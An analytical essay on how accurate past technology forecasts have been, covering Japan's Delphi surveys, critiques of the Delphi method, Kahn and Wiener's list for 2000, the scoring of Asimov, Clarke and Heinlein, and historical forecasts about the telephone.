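| Forecast | Survey | Expected | Judges' reason for failure |
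|---|---|---|---|
| A model city of about a million people with workplaces spread among the homes | 1977 | 1998 | Social problem |
| Organ transplants nearly as common in Japan as in Europe and the United States | 1992 | 2001 | Social problem |
| Disposal of high-level nuclear waste in practical use | 1992 | 2009 | Social problem |
| Widespread electronic newspapers, broadcast and scrambled for subscribers | 1987 | 2001 | Low need |
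| Programming computers by voice | 1977 | 1996 | Low need |
| International ISDN (digital telephone) network reaching almost every country | 1992 | 2004 | Alternative technology |

Surgeons knew how to transplant kidneys, hearts and livers long before the organ transplant forecast was written. The forecast was about how often Japanese hospitals would perform transplants, which depended on the supply of donors and on the law, so better surgery could not have made it come true. Japan did not authorise transplants from brain-dead donors until 1997, and then only with the donor's prior written consent.

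The model city forecast went wrong in a similar way. In it, better urban planning technology led to the mixing of homes and workplaces. But where firms put their offices depends on land prices, zoning and commuting habits, and planners with better tools still have to persuade people to move.

The electronic newspaper is a less clear case. The judges blamed low need, but by 2009 millions of people were reading the news on screens. They read it over the internet, without the broadcast signal and descrambler that the 1987 respondents had in mind, so "alternative technology" would have been at least as good a description. Alternative technology was a frequent reason for failure in information technology, especially communications, and Yokoo puts it at around 30 per cent of the unrealised topics in the fourth and fifth surveys.

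Forecasts that described a service did better than those that named the equipment. The 1971 survey forecast a worldwide reservation network for transport and large hotels by 1980 and direct access to overseas data banks by 1987. The 1987 survey forecast the nationwide exchange of second-hand goods through a network by 1994. These forecasts didn't mention the internet but remained valid after it arrived. The ISDN forecast, made in 1992, was much closer to the internet boom but specified a particular kind of network. Yokoo selected these cases as illustrations, so they are only suggestive.

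There was at least one clear institutional success. The 1971 survey included a nationwide emergency medicine network that would take patients quickly to a suitable hospital, and respondents expected it in 1986. When the 1977 survey repeated the topic, the forecast was 1990. Yokoo considers it largely realised. The state could pay for the change and order it, and hardly anyone had a reason to resist. Even so, the ninth survey added a topic on flexible regional emergency care, because society had changed and the once adequate arrangements no longer suited it.

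### What the rate leaves out

The surveys repeated some topics, so their forecasts were not independent. The second survey forecast effective prevention of cancer metastasis, the spread of a tumour to other organs, for 1993. The third forecast it for 1999 or 2003 (two panels gave different answers), the fourth for 2002 or 2005, and the fifth for 2007 or 2011. In each of these surveys, the earliest date was 15 to 17 years away. The ninth survey forecast the technique for 2023 and its general use for 2032. The date for comprehensive control of city traffic also slipped, from 1983 in the first survey to 2003 in the fifth. Because the totals include each repetition as another forecast, the 4,320 topics represent far fewer independent forecasts.

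There is also no baseline to compare the rate with. Some topics were easy and others were deliberately provocative. Yokoo mentions that the organisers sometimes included incompatible technologies as rival options, which made a perfect score impossible.

Cuhls, a foresight researcher who has worked with the Japanese team since the 1990s, rejects counting how many forecasts came true. If a government reads a forecast and decides not to support the technology, the forecast fails even though the survey was useful. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. In 1972 Japanese ministries used the Delphi results to signal to companies that they should back the fax machine, and its later success was partly a result of the forecast. This influence is useful to planners, but it makes the 70 per cent harder to interpret as a measure of foresight, because the respondents included people with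 influence over the research they were forecasting.

The objection is weaker for the institutional topics, because a ministry can fund the fax machine but can't easily make people donate organs. The influence that Cuhls describes therefore probably raises the share of forecasts that come true more for technologies than for changes in social arrangements.

### Two smaller re-examinations

Evaluations outside Japan are smaller. In the mid-1970s a Delphi panel forecast the future of communications in Hawaii. *Assessing the Validity of the Delphi Technique* (Ono and Wedemeyer, 1994) compared the panel's forecasts of 24 trends and 17 events with 25 communication experts' assessments of the situation sixteen years later, in 1991. The trend forecasts correlated significantly with the experts' assessments, and about half of the events that could be judged had turned out as forecast.

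Ono and Wedemeyer regard this as support for the method, but the support is fairly thin. With at most 17 events, a result of one half is compatible with a true accuracy from about a quarter to about 70 per cent. A panel can also raise its correlation for trends by correctly predicting which will grow more, even if it gets all the amounts wrong. On the other hand, the panel was forecasting one industry in one state, and sixteen years is a long time in communications.

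The other re-examination, reported in *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), was less favourable. Contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast were asked a few years later to review their own predictions. The forecasts proved too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. People usually have a reason to judge their own forecasts kindly, as Kurzweil's 86 per cent illustrates, so the contributors' harsh verdict deserves some weight.

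### Does the procedure make forecasts better?

The share of a Delphi survey's forecasts that come true depends on the experts, the questions and the people judging the outcomes, as well as on the Delphi procedure. To measure the effect of the procedure itself, researchers have to compare it with another way of asking similar experts.

Delphi's sharpest critic, Sackman, worked at RAND. His *Delphi Assessment* (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and related publications and compared the method with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments, including those of the American Psychological Association. Delphi failed nearly all of them. Organisers had no replicable definition of an "expert", and the experts' answers were often indistinguishable from those of laymen. The questions were vague, and respondents gave snap judgements on complex matters. Sackman attributed the consensus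 to group suggestion and recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until somebody had validated it.

The critique is limited because Sackman did not compare Delphi with competing techniques, such as trend extrapolation or scenarios, so it doesn't show whether planners who dropped Delphi would end up with something better. Sackman also admitted that the analysis suggested, but did not prove, that most Delphi results were poor. Sackman inferred from flaws in the method that the forecasts were probably flawed too, with hardly any checking of the forecasts themselves.

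In defending the method, Gordon concedes one of Sackman's main points. He writes that a Delphi panel is not a sample and that its results don't predict what a larger population, or even a different panel, would answer. He sees its value in the ideas and in the reasons people give for extreme positions. In 1964, Gordon and Helmer had offered another defence, arguing that planners have to rely on expert intuition anyway and may as well collect it systematically. Both defences are reasonable, but if another panel could have given other dates, the dates don't show what experts in general expect, though readers normally use them that way.

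*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed studies that compared Delphi groups with ordinary discussion groups and with "statistical" groups, whose members answer separately and never see one another's views. Delphi beat the statistical groups in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat the ordinary groups in five, lost in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperformed other structured procedures.

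If Delphi and a plain average were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would happen only about once in 80 tries, so the first result is probably not luck. A split at least as lopsided as 5 to 1 would happen more than one time in five, so the second result could be luck. The tally also counts a narrow win the same as a large one.

It is unclear how far these laboratory results apply to forecasts over decades, because experimenters need to know the right answer soon and so tend to use general-knowledge questions. RAND recognised this problem early. Dalkey and Brown's *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (1971) tested whether results with almanac facts hold for questions nobody can yet answer, but its forecasting questions covered only the near future. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which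 accompanied Rowe and Wright's review, adds that there are few validation studies and that these often omit the relevant conditions, so it is hard to tell which part of the procedure helps, or when.

The large national surveys may lack the part of the Delphi method that helps. Belton, Cuhls and Wright (2022), in *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys*, found that these surveys involve about 2,000 participants on average and up to about 450 items. Organisers seldom asked participants for their reasons, and when they did, they often summarised and presented them poorly between rounds. The numerical feedback was often a problem too. Belton and colleagues suspect that politics is the cause, since a ministry may care more about showing wide participation than about a good exchange of arguments. They judged the procedure and did not check any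 forecasts. Still, Rowe and Wright's experiments give little reason to trust surveys that leave out much of what distinguishes a Delphi panel from a poll.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Organisers of Delphi studies have often reported convergence as a sign of success. In the 1964 study, the range covering the middle half of the answers typically narrowed to about five-eighths of its original width. But a narrower range is evidence of accuracy only if the respondents moved because they had learned something about the world. If every member of a panel moves halfway towards the median, the spread halves but the median is as far from the truth as before. Anyone who takes the range as a margin of error will then be twice as confident in a forecast that is no more accurate.

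Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, tracked how respondents to the tenth Japanese survey changed their forecasts between rounds. The survey had 932 topics, with 4,309 respondents in the first round and 1,933 in the second. For each topic, respondents forecast when it would be technically realised and when it would be used in Japanese society. Between rounds, the range of dates narrowed for around half of the topics, and the median date moved two or three years later for around a fifth. Most respondents kept their original dates. Among those who changed them, at least twice as many moved towards the most common answer as moved away from it.

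Answers about use in society converged more than those about technical realisation, with the range narrowing for 57 per cent of topics compared with 41 per cent. Fewer than half of the first-round respondents returned, so some of this reflects who dropped out, but the pattern also appears among those who answered both times. Many respondents also seem to have used a rule of thumb for adoption. The most common gap between realisation and use was five years, and nine out of ten people who had chosen a five-year gap kept it, while others revised their gaps from zero or ten years to five. Japanese society probably does not take five years to absorb every one of such a wide variety of technologies, so the consensus about adoption seems to reflect a shared habit of rounding more than shared knowledge.

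The best-known example of a wrong consensus is cloning. The sixth survey asked when it would become possible to clone livestock from a somatic cell (an ordinary body cell, not an egg or sperm), and the experts answered 2015. In February 1997, shortly after they had filled in their questionnaires, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned this way. She had been born the previous July, before the experts answered, so their forecast was about eighteen years too late.

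The respondents of 1971 had made a more accurate forecast much earlier. They expected a technique for producing genetically uniform laboratory animals from somatic cells to arrive in 2000. The two topics differ, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that the experts of the 1990s were more accurate because they knew more biology. Yokoo's explanation is that a median can't reflect a prescient minority, and that Delphi surveys are generally unsuited to sudden breakthroughs. This problem has been especially common in life science. Of the fifth survey's 46 life-science topics with expected dates after 2010, the judges had rated 29 as fully or partially realised by the end of 2009.

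Something similar happened with superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance. In 1986 physicists discovered that some of them work at much higher temperatures than expected. Yokoo and Koshiba report that some respondents to a survey a few months earlier had hinted at an early breakthrough in their comments, but these hints were lost when the organisers combined the answers.

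Outliers aren't necessarily a good guide for planners, because minorities that turn out to be right and wrong can look much the same before the event. People remember the minority that foresaw superconductors because it was right. But a quarter of RAND's science panel gave a direct link between brain and computer a 50% chance by 1990, and they were wrong by decades. The organisers of the tenth Japanese survey compromised by basing their main analysis on the first-round answers, before feedback had pulled the respondents together, and accepted that these were slightly more optimistic.

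## How accurate were well-known futurists?

Well-known futurists sign their forecasts and can be as bold as they like, unlike the members of a Delphi panel. Even leaving aside the dispute over Kurzweil, evaluators have given their forecasts hit rates from almost zero to about 70 per cent. Much of that spread comes from who scored the forecasts and which ones they chose.

### The hundred innovations in *The Year 2000*

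Herman Kahn became known as a nuclear strategist at RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute, a rival think tank, in 1961. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which brought together five years of the institute's work and made Kahn the leading figure in futurology. The book lists one hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities independently rate the hundred forecasts on the list from 1 to 5. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, gives the ratings as 1 for "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true), 2 for "Okay" (a good prediction that had come true), 3 for "Not Yet", 4 for "Oops", and 5 for "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?").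 A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 met that standard.

This rule is strict. If seven judges rate a forecast "Okay" and one rates it "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, unless another judge rates it "Bingo". The scale also mixes two questions, whether the thing happened and how impressive it was to predict it.

The best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. Two of the four worst-rated were about human hibernation, and the other two were cheap ground-based missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for purposes such as mining.

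Two other people have scored the same list. Rantanen (2007), an engineer and science journalist, counted only about 20 innovations as having happened by 2000. He put lasers among the other 80 or so because people used them less than Kahn and Wiener had predicted, although the panel had rated that forecast among the best. By 2000 lasers were reading compact discs, scanning groceries and carrying telephone calls, so the panel's rating seems fairer. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, rescored the list because the panel's figure seemed surprisingly low to him. He found that 49 innovations had clearly occurred and another 25 were close.

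Rantanen also thought the list had missed some major innovations, most notably the personal computer. Hit rates don't count such omissions, so he subtracted something for them and arrived at a rough estimate that 10 per cent of the future is predictable. The subtraction is arbitrary, since nobody can count everything a forecaster failed to mention. But the omissions, as well as the errors, would have hurt a reader who used the list to plan for the year 2000.

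### Why computing did better

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including defence, health, transport, the environment and lifestyle. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while the rate in every other field was about 50 per cent or lower. Without computers and communication, the overall rate would have been below 45 per cent.

Albright thinks computing was easier to predict because its capabilities were already rising steadily in 1967 while its costs fell. Cheaper technology also let more people experiment with it, which kept the trend going. This is plausible, but one successful field can't show that steady trends generally make forecasts reliable. Later futurists extended computing trends and still went wrong. A cost trend can show what people will be able to afford, but not what they will want. Patrick Dixon's *Futurewise* (1998),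 one of the books that Luu scored, correctly predicted that telephone lines would get cheaper, but concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. People bought mobile phones and broadband instead.

The list has little to say about institutions. Its lifestyle items include programmed dreams, harmless ways to overindulge, and better control of appetite and sleep, all of which are products for individuals. The judges disagreed most about vague items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". A few items come closer to describing how an organisation would work:

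- Automated real-time credit and banking systems were common in rich countries by 2000, when a shop could check a customer's card with the bank in seconds.
- Automation in management and production was also common, although managers still made most of the decisions.
- Automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible, but nearly every shop still had staff.

None of these forecasts covers who would lose authority or which rules would change. Muehlhauser chose the list because it was perhaps the easiest part of the book to evaluate. He also found hundreds of other statements in the book that read like predictions. The 45 per cent figure therefore measures Kahn and Wiener's foresight about technology and its adoption, but excludes most of what they wrote about society and politics.

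### How sure were Kahn and Wiener?

Kahn and Wiener wrote that, for each innovation, one could find a responsible opinion giving it "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000. They added that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true. If they gave each one a probability of 92.5 per cent, the 45 hits each add 0.075² to the Brier score and the 55 misses each add 0.925²:

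Brier score = 0.45 × 0.075² + 0.55 × 0.925² = 0.003 + 0.471 ≈ 0.47

Saying 50 per cent for every item would have scored 0.25. Untrained people also do better than this on general-knowledge questions. Muehlhauser cites a review of calibration studies in which people who said they were 90 per cent sure were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time on medium or hard questions.

He also considers a milder reading. Kahn and Wiener may have meant that they agreed most of the innovations had a "great likelihood", which could be anything from 65 to 90 per cent. Some of the items are so radical that it is hard to imagine anyone being almost certain of them. The Brier score would then be between 0.29 and 0.45.

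Muehlhauser rejects the milder reading because of a second list. After the hundred innovations, Kahn and Wiener listed 25 that they called "less likely" and described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds from 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities from 17 to 83 per cent. If every item on the first list was more likely than every item on the second, the hundred must all have had probabilities above 83 per cent.

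That inference is a little too neat, because two lists can differ on average and still overlap. But the choice of reading hardly affects the verdict, since even 65 per cent for every item scores worse than tossing a coin. The choice of scorer matters more:

| Who scored the list | Came true | Brier score at 92.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rantanen | About 20 | 0.69 |
| Albright's panel | About 45 | 0.47 |
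| Hines, clear cases only | 49 | 0.44 |
| Hines, counting close ones | 74 | 0.23 |

Only by counting every close case as a hit do Kahn and Wiener beat the coin, and then only slightly.

Kahn and Wiener denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but they listed some developments as "very likely" and put less likely ones in a separate list. According to American Scientist (1998), Daniel Bell, who chaired the commission behind the study, also described its purpose as sketching "alternative futures" that would follow from different choices. That description fits the book's scenarios but not its "very likely" list.

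### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common objection is that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. In 2022 Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, tried to answer this objection in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He wanted to test people who had thought about technology but were not famous for being right, so he searched for the "Big Three" of science fiction and used the names that came up, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He then commissioned Arb Research to score the predictions in their non-fiction.

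Arb collected 475 files, which covered about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. It extracted the predictions by searching for typical phrases and by reading, and dropped any that had no bearing on technology. Most of the remaining predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. It sorted them by whether they concerned a technology's capabilities, its interaction with the economy, or its interaction with culture. Karnofsky's tables cover predictions at least 30 years ahead and leave out those that Arb found ambiguous or called near misses. Subtracting his figures for capabilities from his totals gives the results for the economy and culture:

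| Writer | All predictions | Capabilities | Economy and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Together | 171 of 389 (44%) | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three were more accurate about what a technology would be able to do than about how it would affect the economy or culture. Even if ambiguous cases and near misses count as wrong, 42 per cent of the capability predictions were right, compared with 31 per cent of the others. The comparison is imperfect because the economic and cultural predictions cover prices and habits as well as institutions, and they may have been bolder.

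Whether a prediction counts as correct can depend on how it is read. In 1964 Clarke predicted that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on earth, and that it would be possible, perhaps within fifty years, to conduct one's business from Tahiti or Bali "just as well" as from London. Arb scored this as correct. Karnofsky assumed that Clarke meant making a business call, not that people would be as productive working remotely. On Karnofsky's reading, this is a successful prediction about communications satellites, but if Clarke did mean equal productivity, it is a much more doubtful prediction about the organisation of work.

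Karnofsky considered Asimov "quite impressive", Clarke solid but hard to judge, and Heinlein inaccurate. One of Heinlein's apparent successes was his prediction that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold. But Karnofsky found another text in which Heinlein predicted that medicine would conquer the cold, so one of the two predictions was bound to be right. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) judged the three not great but not terrible.

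Karnofsky thinks the record looks "fine". In his view, people often get 40 to 50 per cent of their interesting predictions right but express too much confidence in them, and he reads Albright's result the same way. He argues that the three writers were guessing casually, whereas recent forecasts about AI draw on surveys, long reports and training in calibration. He thinks the recent forecasts are good enough to take seriously even if they are no better than Asimov's.

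The argument depends on how hard the predictions were, because being right half the time is impressive only for surprising claims. Arb's scorers rated difficulty from 1, for something generally known at the time, to 5, for "prescient, no trend to go off". But they did so decades later, and people tend to call forecasts "prescient" when they came true. If hindsight had no influence, harder predictions should fail more often. Yet 14 of Clarke's 24 difficult predictions came true (58 per cent), compared with 45 per cent of his others. Asimov's difficult predictions also did slightly better than his others, and only Heinlein's did much worse, with one hit in 17. The numbers are small, but the scorers may have rated some predictions as more difficult because they came true. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark and that others could disagree with his reading of the predictions.

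### Luu's opposite verdict

Luu's survey, which gave the lowest of the figures for Kurzweil at 7 per cent, also covered ten or so other futurists. Among the well-known futurists listed on Wikipedia who had made enough checkable predictions, the highest score was Dixon's 10 per cent. The physicist Michio Kaku, who claimed to avoid other futurists' mistakes by interviewing over 150 scientists, got 3 per cent on the part of his *Visions* (1997) that Luu read. The physicist Gerard O'Neill criticised earlier writers for expecting too much social change and too little technological change. To correct for this, he predicted many space colonies by about 2010. Luu could check only a few of O'Neill's predictions and found none of them correct.

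Luu could not score the two writers on the list who wrote most about organisations and society. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) argues that accelerating change will overwhelm people, but makes few claims that can be checked. Luu found that Toffler's specific forecasts often relied on trends that were about to stop, such as ever-faster travel and population growth. In one of his clearer forecasts, Toffler expected companies and governments to replace bureaucracy between about 1995 and 2020 with "adhocracy", temporary groups with no top-down command. Luu observes that some companies give fewer orders than they once did, but that others use technology to watch their staff more closely than was possible in 1970.

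John Naisbitt's *Megatrends* (1982) presents trends he identified by measuring how much space newspapers gave each subject. Luu compares the predictions to horoscopes. He thought the chapter on the shift from an industrial to an information society was quite good, but the only concrete prediction he found in the part he read was wrong. He still judged Naisbitt's general sense of direction better than that of nearly all the other futurists on the list. Such a writer can be useful to someone who wants to know roughly where society is heading, but a hit rate doesn't measure that usefulness, and predictions this vague can't score badly.

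Luu objects that Karnofsky's method is too generous. He argues that near misses should count as misses, and that Arb accepted some vague statements that no outcome could have contradicted. Counting every ambiguous case and near miss as wrong reduces the combined accuracy rate of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein from 44 to 37 per cent. The first objection alone would lower the rate by less, since some of those cases were undecidable and shouldn't count as misses. Luu accepts that the three writers would still be well ahead of the futurists he assessed. He also doubts that stating probabilities makes recent forecasts better if the numbers behind them are guesses.

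The two men therefore disagree less about the past than their conclusions suggest. They scored different people under different rules, and neither had a baseline. Luu explains more clearly why some forecasters do better. He argues that they know their subject in detail, while famous futurists apply one or two big ideas to everything. His examples include Steve Yegge, a programmer who got about half of his nine predictions right, and Microsoft's internal memos from the 1990s. But Luu chose these examples from memory after he knew the outcomes, so the pattern is only a hypothesis.

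A forecaster can have a high hit rate and still give hardly any idea of what will change. The economist Bryan Caplan reported that he had won all 23 of his public bets, which is good evidence of judgement. But he mostly waits for somebody to make an extreme claim and then bets against it, so he usually bets that nothing dramatic will happen. In 2008, for example, he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 1 January 2020, and he won by a month.

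### The 107 assumptions about 2025

In 1997 Joseph Coates, John Mahaffie and Andy Hines published a book of scenarios about 2025. Eighteen large organisations had paid for the research and asked the three futurists for their best guess. The scenarios rested on 83 "highly probable" assumptions, to which the team added 24 it considered slightly less probable. Hines rated all 107 in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (2009). He judged that only four had already happened, while 71 were on track, eight were coming soon and 24 needed a boost.

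Hines compared the 66 per cent that were on track with a check by Edward Cornish, a long-time editor of *The Futurist*, who found that 23 of 34 forecasts (68 per cent) from a 1967 issue of the magazine were correct. Hines called the two figures "amazingly close", but Cornish was judging outcomes after 30 years, while Hines was predicting that his own forecasts would prove correct sixteen years later.

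Hines asked other members of the Association of Professional Futurists to rate the list, and more than a dozen did. Their average was 3.42, compared with his 4.05, and they were much less optimistic about world politics. The exact meaning of these averages is unclear because the printed scale gives a 1 to forecasts that have already happened and a 4 or 5 to those on track, but Hines treats a higher score as better.

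Now that 2025 has passed, anyone can check the assumptions against what happened. The table covers ten assumptions about changes in how governments, employers or schools work. They are not a random sample, so their hit rate can't be applied to the whole list.

| Assumption for 2025 | Hines in 2009 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Universal online voting in all advanced nations | On track | Miss. Estonia allows it in national elections, but most rich countries don't |
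| New international law regulates migration and citizenship | On track | Miss. The UN's 2018 migration compact is not binding |
| A global currency | On track | Miss |
| Universal smart ID cards with medical, financial and employment records | On track | Miss. Many countries have digital ID, but the United States has no national card |
| A new form of old-age security replaces US Social Security | On track | Miss. Benefits still depend on past earnings |
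| 40% of the workforce outside the traditional office | On track | Depends on the reading |
| Lifelong learning "effectively institutionalized" | Coming soon | Too vague to judge |
| Prominent and effective supranational government | Needs a boost | Miss |
| Electronic referenda influence US national decisions | Needs a boost | Miss. There has been no national referendum |
| National, universal health care in the United States | Needs a boost | Miss. A 2010 law extended coverage, but millions remain uninsured |

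Hines was right to doubt the three assumptions that he thought needed a boost. But of the six he considered on track, five failed and the sixth is unclear. Taken literally, the 40 per cent forecast was already true when it was made, because most nurses, drivers and builders have never worked in an office. If it means people who used to go to an office and now work at home, the figure was too high for 2025, although the pandemic briefly pushed the American share above it in 2020. That shift required the technology, but the forecast did not mention a pandemic.

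Hines's reasoning about online voting shows how such a forecast can go wrong. He expected people to get used to it despite their worries, as they had with online banking. But online voting has much stricter requirements, because a bank can trace and refund a fraudulent payment, while an election authority must keep votes secret and can't easily correct them afterwards.

Several of the book's assumptions about technology and population did much better. Machine translation of text now works well enough for practical use, and professionals commonly use AI as an aid. The team expected a world population of 8.4 billion, and the actual figure was about 8.2 billion. They had rated the forecast about AI among the 24 less probable ones, and the global currency and American universal health care among the 83 highly probable ones.

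### How fame distorts the samples

A forecaster can become famous by luck. Suppose 1,000 futurists make ten predictions apiece, each with a 30 per cent chance of coming true. One or two of the futurists will probably get at least eight right by chance. They will become well known, but on average they will get three of their next ten predictions right. An evaluator who picks futurists known for accurate predictions will therefore overestimate how accurate futurists are in general.

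Choosing futurists for their fame can also lower a sample's measured accuracy. Publishers and broadcasters like dramatic claims, which usually fail, so a list of celebrated futurists may include few of the cautious people who forecast for a living. This may explain part of the gap between Luu's results and the others. Hines complains that reporters looking for a story collect old failed forecasts, such as flying cars. People who deny that prediction is possible like to quote the founder of IBM as saying that there was a world market for about five computers, Rantanen notes, although historians doubt that he ever said it.

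Karnofsky's choice of authors avoids the worst of this, because readers loved Asimov for his stories rather than the accuracy of his forecasts. But Arb could score only the third of the non-fiction that it found in digital form, and people are more likely to reprint and digitise an essay that has aged well. Hines points out that professional futurists' forecasts often belong to clients who keep them private, so researchers can't score many of these futurists.

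Scores also depend on who does the scoring. Kurzweil, Cornish and Hines rated their own predictions, or their own magazine's, and gave them scores of 86, 68 and 66 per cent. Outsiders who counted only clear successes have not scored any of the futurists in this section above 50 per cent, except on selected subsets such as computing. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in accuracy, since the raters judged different lists of predictions, but Kurzweil and Hines both scored lower when other people rated the same predictions.

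## Are a technology's social effects harder to foresee than the technology itself?

The judges of Japan's surveys blamed social obstacles for some of the failed forecasts, and the three science-fiction writers did better on capabilities than on economics and culture. Both results are indirect evidence that social effects are harder to foresee. George Wise, a historian of technology, tested this more directly in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976). He compared predictions that Americans made in those years about technical changes and their effects with what had happened. The predictions about effects were significantly less accurate.

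"Significantly" is a statistical term here, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. The gap may not have been large.

Fewer than half of the predictions Wise examined had come true or were on the way to doing so. This is a lenient standard, because by 1976 even the most recent predictions were more than 35 years old.

Wise also found that general technical knowledge had at best a weak relationship with accuracy, and knowledge of the specific subject had none. This is evidence against the idea that forecasts of social effects have a worse record only because engineers predict machines and journalists predict society. If that were the whole explanation, the experts should have done clearly better overall.

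Surprisingly, predictions that things would stay the same did not differ significantly in accuracy from predictions of change, although a baseline of "no change" is often more accurate than confident forecasters. The likely reason is that people seldom predict continuity unless somebody has just predicted a change. A sceptic who writes that aeroplanes will never carry paying passengers is addressing a contested question, whereas a baseline covers every question, contested or not.

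Not every study has found a pattern to which forecasts succeed. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins could not build a model that predicted a forecast's accuracy.

### What people expected of the telephone

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his students searched official documents, speeches, marketing literature and the technical press for predictions about the telephone. For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), they found 186 made between its invention in 1876 and the Second World War.

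Pool sorted forecasts about the telephone into four types, which Book and Frontani (2002) later reused in *Forecasting the Internet*. In type A, the forecast is that people will use the telephone in a certain way. In type B, it is that they will do so and society will change as a result. In type C, it is that society will change because telephones are common, without specifying a use. Type D is everything else. Type A forecasts are about adoption, while types B and C include the forecasts of institutional change.

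According to Elon University's timeline *1870s – 1940s*, people expected the telephone to strengthen democracy, take business from the post office, let people move out of the cities, reduce loneliness, help both the police and criminals, and promote world peace. The table adds a few forecasts by named people, with their outcomes.

| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wires will join homes, shops and factories to a central office, and one city to another | Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor, 1878 | Right |
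| Two people hundreds of miles apart will see each other as they talk | Kate Field, a journalist who knew Bell, 1878 | Right, but video calls became common only in the twenty-first century |
| Telephones will work without wires | John J. Carty, later chief engineer of the telephone company AT&T, 1891 | Right |
| A world telephone system will require a common language or understanding of languages, and unite humanity in peace | Carty | The system exists, but world peace does not |
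| Britain needs telephones less than America because it has plenty of messengers | William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, 1878 | Right for decades, then wrong |
| The telephone will defeat crime | Journalists and reformers | Wrong |

Carty's two forecasts are useful to compare because the same engineer made both. He was right about wireless telephony, which depended on physics and engineering. His forecast of peace also depended on whether people would stop fighting once they could talk to one another, and his knowledge of telephones gave him no special insight into that.

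Forecasters also misjudged what people would use the telephone for. According to White's *News and Entertainment by Telephone (1876-1930)*, a company in Budapest began sending entertainment to homes by telephone in 1893, but its American offshoot did less well. Most people used the telephone for private conversations.

### Why some telephone forecasters did better

Pool found that the best forecasts came from people who considered the technology and the market together. In 1878, for example, Bell wrote from London to the organisers of a new telephone company, who needed to know what they would be selling and to whom. At the time, a customer typically rented a pair of telephones and a private line between two buildings. Bell described a network in which any subscriber could reach any other through a central office. He knew enough about the technology to see that this was possible, and he had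 thought about why customers would want it.

Most of the forecasts Pool collected contained little market analysis, but including it did not guarantee accuracy. Preece knew the technology as well as almost anyone in Britain, and his point about cheap messengers was a market argument. That argument held for a generation, since by 1914 the United States had about ten telephones for every hundred people and Britain fewer than two. But he wrongly assumed that messengers would stay cheap and that a telephone was only a substitute for them.

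Pool's result is also hard to use as advice, because the people who combined technical and market knowledge were often building the network, so their forecasts were partly plans. By 1907 AT&T had a near monopoly of American telephone and telegraph service, and its president, Theodore Vail, was arguing that a monopoly could run the network most efficiently. A company in that position can do a lot to make its forecasts about telephone lines come true, but it can't bring about world peace. This may be why Pool found that forecasters with both kinds of knowledge did better, while Wise, who studied predictions about many technologies, found that expertise hardly mattered.

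### The forecast that the telephone would defeat crime

Pool noticed that the forecasts about crime came from journalists and reformers, not from telephone companies or law enforcement experts. Their reasoning was plausible, because a victim with a telephone could call for help at once, and the telegraph had set an encouraging precedent. In 1845 a murderer took a train to London, but a telegraph message describing him as dressed like a Quaker got there first and led to his arrest. Gay, in *The Man in the Quaker Hat*, treats that message as the start of a new era in police communication, and adds that criminals soon used the railways too, both to escape and to find new places to rob.

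The same happened with the telephone. The timeline's list includes forecasts that it would help the police and that it would help criminals, and both were right. Only the forecast that it would defeat crime overall was wrong. Between 1960 and 1980, as the share of American households with a telephone rose from about 78 to 93 per cent, the recorded crime rate roughly tripled. The telephone may have caused some of that increase by making crimes easier to report.

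### Pool's own forecasts

In the early 1980s, Pool forecast that linked computers would form an open, free-wheeling communications system and that regulators would challenge its openness. This describes the internet's first decades well. In *What Next?*, a lecture on Pool's legacy, Etheredge (1997) recalls that Pool also expected the new communications to begin changing some "unnatural institutions", including the nation-state, large hierarchical bureaucracies and the megacity.

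The nation-state and the large bureaucracy still exist, and the number of cities with more than ten million people has more than tripled since Pool died in 1984. His forecast isn't a clear miss, because he gave no dates and "begin to change" is a weak claim. But he was much more accurate about the network than about the institutions, even though he knew more about the errors of earlier forecasters than almost anyone.

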